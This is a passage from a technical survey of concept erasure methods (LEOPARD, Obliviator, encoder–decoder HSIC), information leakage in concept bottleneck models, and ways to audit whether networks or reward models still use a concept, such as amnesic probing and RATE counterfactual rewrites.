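To defeat every possible predictor, an eraser has to make the entire distribution of the representation the same for each class. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for an orthogonal projection that does this. Their method, LEOPARD, compares two classes $P$ and $Q$ by the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

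Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $P$, $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $Q$, and $k$ measures similarity, falling from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart. The discrepancy compares similarity within the classes with similarity between them. With the usual Gaussian form of $k$, the discrepancy is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ are identical.

LEOPARD trains the projection to make this discrepancy small. The designer chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the concept. A version that first applies a projection based on LEACE works better, because the basic method handles strong linear signals poorly. There is no proof that a projection can bring the discrepancy to zero without discarding most of the representation.

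Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, is not limited to projections. It trains a series of networks to reduce the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion*, or HSIC. This measure looks for a function $f$ of the representation and a function $g$ of the concept that vary together:

$$\max_{f,\,g}\ \operatorname{Cov}\big(f(X),\, g(Z)\big)$$

The search covers smooth functions of limited size, and HSIC sums the squared strengths of all the independent patterns it finds. In the example with activations of $\pm 1$ and $\pm 3$, it would detect the link between the class and the squared activation. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the concept are statistically independent.

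Obliviator recombines each network's outputs to bring out task information, using only combinations that do not covary with the concept. This gives the next network a better starting point. In the experiments, this brought nonlinear probes close to chance on all three text datasets. Independence is guaranteed if the true HSIC reaches zero, but training on a finite sample is not guaranteed to get it there.

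Simai and colleagues use HSIC too, but have a different way of preserving everything else. An encoder $e$ turns the original representation $x$ into an erased one, and a decoder $d$ tries to rebuild $x$ from the erased version and the concept label $c$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - d(e(x), c) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \text{HSIC}(e(X), C)$$

averaged over the examples. Because the decoder receives the concept separately, the encoder does not need to include it. For the earlier applicants, whose activations were experience and the sum of experience and gender, the encoder can output experience alone, and the decoder can add gender back to recover both activations exactly.

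The paper proves that if reconstruction is perfect and the erased representation is independent of the concept, the erasure preserves as much information about the original as any erasure could. Independence is one of the theorem's conditions, so the proof does not show that training removes the concept. The theorem also assumes that everything worth keeping is unrelated to the concept. If men in the sample had more experience on average, experience would be correlated with gender, and the encoder could not keep all the information about experience while erasing gender.

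The table compares the methods on biographies represented by BERT. The first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the rest are approximate figures from Simai and colleagues, who used different probes. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
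| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | 56% | 61% |
| Conditional encoder–decoder | 56% | 74% |

The encoder–decoder did best, and it did not use profession labels. On LLaMA 3.2 representations, it kept 81% accuracy for profession, but probes could still predict gender with about 63% accuracy, so the erasure was less complete.

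*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) reports another improvement over Obliviator. Its method repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves each representation to make the probe less accurate, but only in directions in which nearby natural representations vary. It trains a new probe every eight rounds, because a new one can find information that the old one missed. The paper also points out that Obliviator can change the number of activations, which makes it hard to put the erased representation back into the original network. All these results come from tests with a limited set of probes, and a stronger probe might recover more.

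### The unavoidable cost

Some loss of accuracy comes from the eraser, but some is unavoidable when the task label depends on the concept. Akbari and colleagues used tweets to test how an imbalance affects erasure. In one version, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African American English. Suppose happy and sad tweets are equally common, and an eraser has removed every trace of dialect from the representation a classifier uses. The classifier then has to label the same share of tweets "happy" in both dialects.

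If that share is 50%, the best it can do is this:

| Tweet | Share of all tweets | Labelled happy | Labelled sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, African American English | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Sad, African American English | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Happy, Standard American English | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Sad, Standard American English | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The correct labels add up to 0.70, so the classifier is right at most 70% of the time, even if the original representation revealed every tweet's sentiment. If the classifier labels a share $p$ of each dialect "happy", it mislabels at least $0.8 - p$ of the African American English tweets and at least $p - 0.2$ of the others. These average 0.3, so no choice of $p$ brings the error below 30%. In general, when two groups are equally common, the error is at least half the difference between their rates.

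Akbari and colleagues found that the trade-off worsened as the imbalance grew. They attribute this to biased sampling, which gives the eraser a misleading estimate of how the representation depends on dialect. That may be part of the reason, but if the test tweets have the same imbalance, even a perfect eraser cannot avoid the 30% error.

When sentiment and dialect are unrelated, dialect can be erased without reducing sentiment accuracy, so any loss comes from the method. On a balanced set of tweets, LEOPARD lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 70.2%, and a probe could still predict dialect with 57.2% accuracy. Two older nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9% and reduced dialect accuracy to 53.7%. Obliviator lost very little sentiment accuracy when it could use the sentiment labels.

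Obliviator also preserved more accuracy in predicting profession on representations from larger language models than on those from BERT. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between erasure and accuracy reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a real-world link. Better representations can reduce the loss of accuracy caused by the method, but they cannot remove the minimum loss that follows from the labels.

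Full erasure also causes conditional leakage in cases like this one. The conflict that He and colleagues proved for linear guardedness also holds for full independence. If the representation is still informative about the task, it must contain some information about the concept within a task class. In the table, the classifier correctly labels all happy tweets in Standard American English, but only 62.5% of those in African American English. A happy tweet labelled "sad" is therefore certain to be in African American English.

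## Does allowing only approved concepts close the gap?

The erasers described so far remove a named concept and leave everything else in the representation. Designers can instead list the concepts that may influence a decision and route every decision through those concepts. Anything unlisted, including proxies that nobody thought of, should then be unable to affect the decision.

A network with this design is a *concept bottleneck model*. An encoder $g$ turns the input $x$ into one score for each listed concept, and a predictor $f$ computes the output from the scores alone:

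$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) uses the example of grading arthritis. The encoder scores signs such as bone spurs, and the predictor estimates the severity from those scores. The paper reports errors about as low as those of standard networks. People can also inspect the scores and correct a wrong one, and the predictor then updates its estimate.

### How one score carries two messages

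A *hard* concept value is yes or no. A *soft* value is a probability, such as 0.94 for "stripes present", and can carry information beyond the concept itself.

Suppose a network has to tell zebras from tigers, in equal numbers, and "stripes present" is the only permitted concept. Every animal has stripes, so the concept's true value doesn't help. But the zebras are photographed on grass and the tigers on snow, and the encoder's score for "stripes present" is 0.91 on grass and 0.94 on snow. Both scores mean "almost certainly striped", but a predictor with a threshold of 0.925 classifies every animal correctly by using the background, which is not a permitted concept.

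Training can favour this code. In *joint* training, developers fit both parts at once by minimising the label loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss. Under the usual logarithmic loss, scoring the zebras 0.91 instead of 0.94 raises the average concept loss by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.94 - \ln 0.91) \approx 0.016$$

while the label loss can fall from $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to nearly zero. The code pays off unless $\lambda$ is above about 43, and a narrower gap between the two scores would cost even less.

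Developers can remove this incentive. In *sequential* training, they first fit the encoder to the concepts, then freeze it and fit the predictor to its scores. In *independent* training, they fit the predictor to the true concept values and give it the encoder's scores only when the model is in use.

### Leakage experiments

In this literature, *leakage* means any information that the scores carry beyond the listed concepts. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues tested for it in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), using 36,369 knee X-rays and ten medical concepts. They trained models with a single concept in each bottleneck and compared each model with an "oracle" that predicted the arthritis grade from that concept's true value. A model that passes on only the concept should not do much better than the oracle.

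The jointly trained models did far better than the oracle, with a typical error of 0.44 to 0.50 grades, depending on the concept, against 0.59 to 0.80. With the tenth concept alone, their error was 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten. Independent training gave errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to the oracle's. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that it may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended.

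Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training can leak even though the encoder never learns from the label. Their task was to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the two permitted concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were always false and a predictor using the true concept values could only guess. A predictor using the encoder's scores was right 69% of the time.

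The scores were informative because a classifier's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. Among the other digits, odd and even ones tend to lie at different distances from that boundary. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives a geometric explanation in which the encoder projects the data onto a few directions and preserves some of the data's structure.

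Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when the list of concepts is incomplete. They generated data with three unrelated yes/no concepts and asked whether at least two were true. Knowing only two of the concepts settles the answer half the time and leaves even odds otherwise, which limits accuracy to 75% and the AUC to 0.875. A jointly trained model with only those two concepts in its bottleneck reached an AUC of 0.999. Each of its two scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare, unlabelled score to hold the missing concept lowered that AUC only to about 0.7.

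### Hard values and what they cost

Rounding 0.91 and 0.94 to "yes" removes the information encoded in the difference between them. Rounded values can still carry extra information if the encoder gets the concept wrong in a regular pattern, but engineers can count those errors.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared soft and hard models on two tasks. One was to compute a warning score for hospital patients from 22 concepts such as "severe fever", and the other was to identify 200 bird species from 112 concepts. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model got every concept right, and the percentage in which it got the label right.

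| Model | Patients: concepts | Patients: label | Birds: concepts | Birds: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the joint model almost never got all the bird concepts right, yet it classified the species correctly in 82.1% of photographs, compared with 79.5% for the ordinary hard model. Havasi and colleagues attribute the hard model's lower accuracy to its encoder, which predicts each concept separately and so cannot represent that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other. Their *autoregressive* encoder predicts the concepts one after another, using the earlier ones as inputs. With this encoder, the hard model's accuracy was within a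 percentage point of the best soft model's on birds and higher than every soft model's on patients, although each pass through the patient data took 173 seconds instead of 27. The bird comparison is not quite even, because the hard models also had a more flexible predictor.

In both tasks, the listed concepts captured everything in the input that bore on the label. When a list falls short of that, a hard model has to lose accuracy. Havasi and colleagues measure the shortfall with a completeness score:

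$$C = \frac{I(y;\,c)}{I(y;\,c,\,x)}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $y$ the label, $c$ the true concepts and $x$ the input. In the three-concept task, the two listed concepts supply half of the one bit needed, so $C = 0.5$.

To recover the lost accuracy, Havasi and colleagues added a *side channel* of extra yes/no values that the network chooses for itself. *Concept Bottleneck Models* had raised the concern that such a channel would make human corrections useless, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) still lists this among its drawbacks. Havasi and colleagues found that corrections worked about as well as before. For exclusion, the problem is that a side channel lets unlisted information through by design. They can average out the channel when making predictions, but that gives up the accuracy it added.

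A long list of approved concepts is a risk even when every value is hard and correct. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by dividing the space of digit images with random flat boundaries and recording which side of each boundary an image fell on. Ten of these hard values predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 73% accuracy, and a hundred with 78%. The soft versions reached 83% and 92%.

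### Measuring and limiting leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the label that the soft scores $\hat{c}$ add to the hard values $c$:

$$I(y;\hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

For the zebras and tigers this is one bit, because the two species are equally likely given the hard value, and the scores show which one it is. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead subtracts the best accuracy possible with the true concepts from the model's accuracy, which gives 50 percentage points here. That measure can miss leakage in a model that makes other mistakes, because the accuracy lost to those mistakes can offset the accuracy gained from leakage.

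*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". To detect this kind of problem, the paper ranks concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label. Starting with the least relevant concepts, it trains one linear classifier to predict the label from their true values and another to predict it from the model's scores for them. If the second classifier does much better, the scores contain information other than the concepts they are supposed to represent.

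One remedy, proposed by Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, is to penalize any information in a concept's score that isn't about that concept. In the animal example, this penalty would push the scores 0.91 and 0.94 closer together. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* restricts which concepts may influence which other concepts and labels, and reports that this reduces leakage.

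*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage can be benign, in that a model may use it to make up for missing concepts while people can still correct the model. But correction can fail, as in the zebra example. If someone confirms that a zebra has stripes by setting the score to 1, the score passes the threshold of 0.925 and the predictor outputs "tiger".

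*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines two conditions that were supposed to rule out such harm. The first is that a side channel carries all the information about the label that the concepts lack, and the second is that information about each concept stays in that concept's score. The paper proves that correcting a concept can raise the expected squared error by any amount, even when the second condition holds exactly and the first very nearly does. Its remedy penalises the model during training whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss, which made harmful corrections rarer and less harmful. This makes a leaky model easier to correct, but a designer who wanted to exclude the background would still have a model that uses it.

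### Choosing the concepts for a policy

A policy can also have a concept bottleneck, choosing actions from concept estimates as a classifier would choose labels. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trained such policies jointly for groups of agents and tested for leakage by replacing the agents' concept estimates with the true values. If a policy performs worse with the true values, it was probably using other information in the estimates.

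Someone still has to choose which concepts to approve. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, propose that designers may drop a concept only if the remaining concepts still distinguish every pair of states that need different actions. For the driving policy, two scenes that differ only in the brake light call for the same action, so designers can drop the brake light concept. A scene with a pedestrian and one without call for different actions, so designers must keep at least one concept that distinguishes them.

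A guarantee on performance needs a stricter condition, which compares how good each action is. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards, with each later step discounted by a factor $\gamma$. The error of a concept list is the largest difference in $Q$ between two states that it merges:

$$\epsilon = \max_{s,s' \text{ merged}}\; \max_a\, |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|$$

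The best policy limited to those concepts then loses at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the best policy overall. If $\epsilon$ is zero, nothing is lost. Otherwise the bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the bound says nothing unless $\epsilon$ is below 0.005.

The selection algorithm, DRS, samples states from a trained policy without a bottleneck and estimates their action values, $Q$. It then picks a fixed number of concepts that minimize the total difference in $Q$ between merged states while separating at least 75% of the pairs that need different actions. Raman and colleagues prove that one version of DRS finds the list with the smallest possible $\epsilon$. The version they tested drops one of the proof's constraints because that worked better.

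DRS was compared with random selection and two simpler rules in five simulated environments, with each method keeping a quarter of the candidate concepts. Given true concept values, DRS beat the best alternative by 159% in CartPole, 44% in an insulin-dosing task, 28% in the maze game MiniGrid and 5% in the Atari game Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong. In MiniGrid it kept three of the four concepts for the direction the agent faces, which the simpler rules left out. On the bird photographs, both DRS and a rule that picks the concepts that vary most chose the same 112 of 312 concepts that researchers had earlier picked by hand, so the match is weak evidence for the DRS criterion.

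When an encoder had to predict the concepts from images, DRS or a variant that allows for encoder errors matched or beat the alternatives, or came close, in all four environments tested, including Pong. Raman and colleagues say that in Pong the chosen concepts made better use of the encoder's uncertainty. Leakage could also explain the Pong result, because they trained sequentially and passed on unrounded scores, the combination that leaked in the digit experiment. They did not measure leakage.

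Selecting concepts for their relevance to decisions is also a different goal from excluding unwanted ones. If using gender increases reward, states that differ in gender will have different action values, and the algorithm will select concepts that distinguish them. Designers would have to remove gender from the candidate concepts first, and the algorithm would then select the remaining concepts that best substitute for it.

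### Reward models built from concepts

A concept bottleneck is attractive for a reward model because it offers a direct way to exclude a bias such as length. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, score each answer on ten concepts, including correctness, helpfulness and verbosity, and add up the scores with weights that depend on the prompt $x$:

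$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y)$$

The answer $y$ can affect the reward only through the ten scores. The earlier *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) also combines several named scores, but Laguna and colleagues object that some of its concepts are redundant and that nobody had evaluated the individual scores.

Their own experiment tested how to train a reward model with fewer concept labels. A language model provided the labels by comparing pairs of answers on each concept. Choosing the comparisons expected to most reduce the reward model's uncertainty raised concept accuracy faster than choosing at random, while accuracy in predicting the preferred answer stayed about the same.

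The experiment cannot show whether the bottleneck keeps out unlisted influences, because the researchers computed the "preferred" answer as a weighted sum of the same ten concepts. Human preferences may also depend on concepts outside the list. The concept scores are soft and trained jointly with the preferences, and Laguna and colleagues warn that concept bottlenecks are vulnerable to leakage.

Even without leakage, a permitted concept can be a proxy for an excluded one. Suppose a designer sets the weight on verbosity to zero, but the judge rates answers 0.1 points more helpful per hundred extra words at equal quality. If helpfulness has a weight of 2, the reward still rises by 0.2 points for every hundred words of padding. Hard values would only make this bonus increase in steps, and the penalty of Almudévar and colleagues would not remove it, because the preference for length is part of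 how the judge labels helpfulness.

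## How can one tell whether a concept is still used?

Suppose the designer of a reward model erases verbosity from its representation and wants to check that padding no longer affects the scores. The usual check is to train a probe, but as earlier examples showed, a probe can miss information that is present or find information that the network does not use. The designer has to change something and see how the scores respond.

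### Why a probe also reads correlated features

A probe for gender will use profession if that makes its guesses more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on correlated features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

Their proof assumes ideal conditions for the probe. One part of the representation changes only with the concept, a separate part carries the task information, and the first part alone separates the concept's two classes. The probe is linear and maximises its *margin*, the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary on such data if training runs long enough.

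For example, the first activation might be positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, and the second positive for men and negative for women.

| Person | Original | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Male surgeon | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| Female surgeon | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −3) | (1, −1) |
| Male nurse | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |

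The second activation predicts gender perfectly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both activations equally is also always right, but its margin is $\sqrt{2}$, so training leads to that probe instead. The people closest to the ideal boundary are a male surgeon and a female nurse, and using profession moves both further from the boundary. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe will use the task features whenever they separate the concept's classes among the examples nearest the ideal boundary, whatever the rest of the data look like.

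### Erasing more than the concept

INLP removes the direction that the probe found, which in this example mixes gender with profession. Before the projection, a classifier that uses only the first activation labels all six people correctly without relying on gender. After the projection, the same classifier depends on gender. It labels two women as surgeons and two men as nurses, and it cannot classify the two people at (0, 0).

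Kumar and colleagues proved that if the probe puts any weight on the task features, the first projection corrupts those features and later projections cannot restore them.

Adversarial training can fail for a similar reason. Suppose the profession and gender activations are (1, 1) for male surgeons, (3, −1) for female surgeons, (−1, −1) for female nurses and (−3, 1) for male nurses, and the four groups are equally common. An encoder that adds the two activations outputs 2 for all surgeons and −2 for all nurses, so an adversary can't guess gender from the output better than chance. But the encoder uses gender as much as profession. Changing a male surgeon's gender activation from 1 to −1 would lower his output from 2 to 0. Training can favour this encoder because it separates the professions by a wider margin than profession alone does. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, an encoder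 that uses the concept can beat one that doesn't on the task, while the adversary is equally accurate on both.

The researchers then tested networks that did not have to meet these assumptions:

| Data | Task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "never" |
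| Twitter-PAN16 | Did the tweet mention another user? | The author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet's sentiment positive? | The author's race |

To have a case with a known answer, they trained "clean" classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept. Nothing in this training should make a classifier rely on the concept, so a good eraser should not change its behaviour. Instead, INLP eventually reduced the clean classifier's accuracy to 50% on the synthetic text, and did so faster when the task and the concept were more strongly associated. When the two were associated at all, accuracy fell to chance on MultiNLI and below 60% on both sets of tweets.

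Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In one synthetic dataset, the task and concept labels agreed 80% of the time. At the round when task accuracy began to drop, changing the sentence length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before erasure.

Adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words in MultiNLI but left a substantial amount, and it made no significant difference on the tweets. It also made a clean MultiNLI classifier start to use negation. The probe's accuracy did little to reveal this. If the task and concept labels agree 80% of the time, a probe can predict the concept with 80% accuracy from a representation containing only task information, so the probe can reach that accuracy whether or not the concept has been removed.

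Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed a *spuriousness score*, which looks at the cases where the usual association breaks. For MultiNLI, these are contradictions without negation words and non-contradictions with them. The score compares a classifier $f$ with a clean one on this minority group:

$$\psi(f) = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of } f \text{ on the minority group}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier on the minority group}}\,\right|$$

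If the clean classifier is right 80% of the time and $f$ is right 60% of the time, the score is 0.25. On the synthetic text, where the researchers could edit the concept directly, the score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of those edits. However, general damage to the classifier also raises the score. In this example, a classifier that guesses at random would score 0.375 without using the concept, so the score can be interpreted only together with the accuracy on the majority group.

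Later work has confirmed that erasing a concept can harm performance on the task, and has found ways to reduce the harm. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, tested erasers on Waterbirds, a set of images in which 95% of the training birds appear against their usual background of land or water. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background was 56.5% with no erasure and 13.7% after LEACE erased the background from the representation. They then trained a small network to change the representation so that erasing the background would remove less information about the bird. Applying LEACE after this step gave 74.5%. With or without the added step, their linear probe could recover little information about the background after LEACE.

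### Stricter probes

A linear probe that performs at chance is weak evidence that the background is gone, and it is no evidence on the data used to fit LEACE. An auditor needs new examples and a probe trained from scratch on the erased representation, as in the work of Avitan and colleagues. They also compared erasers only under the same limit on damage to other concepts, because an eraser that destroys all information will pass any probe test.

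Testing with only one kind of nonlinear probe can understate how much of a concept remains. Simai and colleagues erased dialect from representations of tweets, then tried to recover it with three kinds of probe. Always guessing the more common dialect was right 50.1% of the time. A neural network reached 52.9%, a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel 56.0%, and a method that copies the labels of the most similar examples 57.3%. Using only the neural network would have led to an estimate of under three percentage points of leakage instead of about seven.

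In 2026, auditors have also begun training separate probes within each task class to catch the conditional leakage described above. He et al. average the AUCs across classes, weighting each class by its number of pairs with different values of the concept. They also advise checking each class separately, because the average can hide a class in which the attack works. Pont and Garth likewise supplemented their linear check with linear and nonlinear probes that account for the true task label.

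He and colleagues also proved that if an attack on the whole dataset has a higher AUC than guessing the concept from the task label alone, there is conditional leakage. If the attack's AUC is no higher, the result is inconclusive, as in their X-ray example.

### Erasing a concept to see whether it matters

*Amnesic probing* tests whether a network uses a concept by erasing it, passing the altered representation to the remaining layers and measuring how much the output suffers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced the method with two controls, because any change to a representation can do harm:

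- They removed an equal number of random directions. If this does as much damage as removing the concept, the test provides no evidence of use.
- They added the concept's true labels back and retrained the output layer. If performance does not recover, the erasure removed more than the concept.

One experiment tested whether BERT used a property by erasing it from the model's final layer and measuring the change in word accuracy. The model received full sentences and had to output each word. A linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, while always guessing the more common answer would have given 59.3%. Yet erasing this information did not reduce word accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Erasing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reduced it to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. Across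 the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing the property reduced word accuracy.

The quality of the test depends on the eraser. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for three properties. The table shows the percentage of words BERT got right after each erasure.

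| Property erased | INLP | Random, matched to INLP | LEACE | Random, matched to LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

INLP used 779 projections to erase grammatical relations and 765 to erase fine parts of speech, in a space of 768 dimensions. Removing that many random directions destroys nearly everything, so random removal is not a useful control for INLP. LEACE needed to remove only 41 directions for grammatical relations and 45 for fine parts of speech, and it did more damage than random removal for all three properties. Mean projection, which also works from class averages, gave similar results.

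Passing the random control does not prove that the network uses the concept, because the control compares amounts of damage and cannot identify which information caused it. Kumar and colleagues point out that their clean classifiers also lost accuracy after INLP, so someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that those classifiers used the concept. LEACE does not fully avoid this problem. In the six-person example, men have a higher average profession activation than women, so equalising the averages also changes the profession activations.

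Restoring the labels is only a partial safeguard, because it gives the network information in a new and convenient form. When Elazar and colleagues restored coarse parts of speech, word accuracy was 97.3%, higher than before the erasure.

If a network passes both controls, the erased directions matter to its output and carry the concept or something closely tied to it. If erasure has no effect, the network did not need the linear information at that layer. It might still have used the concept earlier, encoded it nonlinearly, or rebuilt it afterwards. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

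Replacing a concept's value may be a more reliable test than erasing it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". They checked each change with separate probes, trained on new data in which the two nouns' grammatical numbers were unrelated, so that relying on one noun's number would not help a probe predict the other's. *Completeness* measures how fully a method changes the subject's number, and *selectivity* measures how little it disturbs the other noun's number. Both range from 0 to 1.

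| Method | Change to the subject's number | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Replaces it, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Replaces it, nonlinearly | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| INLP | Erases it | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| R-LACE | Erases it | 0.30 | 0.78 |

These results are for the final layer. In layers 1 to 9, the nonlinear replacements had the best balance of the two measures. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but moves each representation across their boundaries instead of projecting it onto them. Canby and colleagues argue that the objections to tests of this kind therefore apply mostly to erasure.

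The comparison may underrate erasure, however. Complete erasure should make the checking probe assign equal probability to singular and plural, but the probe was never trained on subjects without a number and may respond to them unpredictably. Canby and colleagues suggest that this likely explains the low scores. It is also a reason to prefer replacement, since the later layers have processed plural subjects before.

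### Pairs that differ only in the concept

One can also change the concept in the input. A *counterfactual pair* consists of two inputs that differ only in the concept, such as cheerful and gloomy versions of the same answer. If a reward model gives them different scores, the concept affected the score. This test doesn't require access to the network's activations or assumptions about how the network encodes the concept.

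If the two inputs in a pair differ only in the concept, a difference in their scores shows that the model uses the concept in that case. A negative result covers only the pairs tested. Auditors should check the spread of the differences as well as their mean, because opposite effects can cancel out in the mean.

Clean pairs, which differ only in the concept being tested, are hard to make. For instance, no two answers differ only in length, because the extra words also add content. A person or language model asked to lengthen an answer might add an example, a caveat or a friendly remark, and the reward model could be responding to any of these.

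Comparing existing long and short answers is worse, since they may differ in many other ways. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) call this the naive method in *RATE*. They instead ask a language model to rewrite each answer, changing only one attribute. They found that GPT-4o was good at changing the requested attribute but also made other changes, such as correcting typos.

Their solution is to rewrite twice. Let $y$ be an answer with the attribute, $y'$ a rewrite without it, and $y''$ a rewrite of $y'$ that puts the attribute back. The two estimates of the attribute's effect on the reward $R$ are

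$$\text{one rewrite: } R(y) - R(y') \qquad\qquad \text{RATE: } R(y'') - R(y')$$

averaged over many answers. For answers that start without the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. Both texts in the RATE comparison have been through the language model, so changes that it makes every time cancel out.

One test of RATE measured whether a reward model's score depended on a film review beginning with a vowel, which should not matter. The researchers added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to remove the initial vowel, then rewrote the result to restore one, and both rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the vowel appear to lower the score by two points, because GPT-4o also fixed the typos. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate of zero. As the researchers added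 more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

In a second test, Reber and colleagues measured the effect of length on a classifier that scores the sentiment of film reviews. They varied how often long reviews were positive, which strongly affected the naive estimate. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the RATE estimate did not change.

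On widely used reward models, the naive method also gave much larger estimates than RATE for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent length bias may come from the evaluation data. NCSOFT built one of the models to correct several biases in an earlier model, including length bias. By RATE's estimates, it improved less on length than the naive comparison indicated, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

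The proof that RATE is unbiased assumes that a rewrite's unintended changes do not depend on its direction, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effects of everything else. Rewrites that change length can easily violate the first assumption. Suppose a reward model ignores length but gives half a point for a warm tone, and the rewriter makes answers warmer when it lengthens them and blunter when it shortens them. RATE then compares a long, warm answer with a short, blunt one and wrongly attributes half a point to length, an error that a third and fourth rewrite would not correct.

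An auditor could look for this by measuring the tone of both rewrites, but only if they think to check tone. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging the quality of rewrites is subjective. They also note that removing an attribute from answers that have it can have a different effect from adding it to answers that lack it, so auditors should decide which effect they care about.

### Changing the environment

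Engineers can test a robot or a car by making a physical change and letting its sensors pick it up. For example, a mechanic can wire the brake light to stay on and see whether the car slows down. This avoids the artificial inputs created by editing an image or an activation, and it covers every route by which the change can reach the controller. It also shows how the policy's first reaction affects what it observes next, which a test on single frames would miss.

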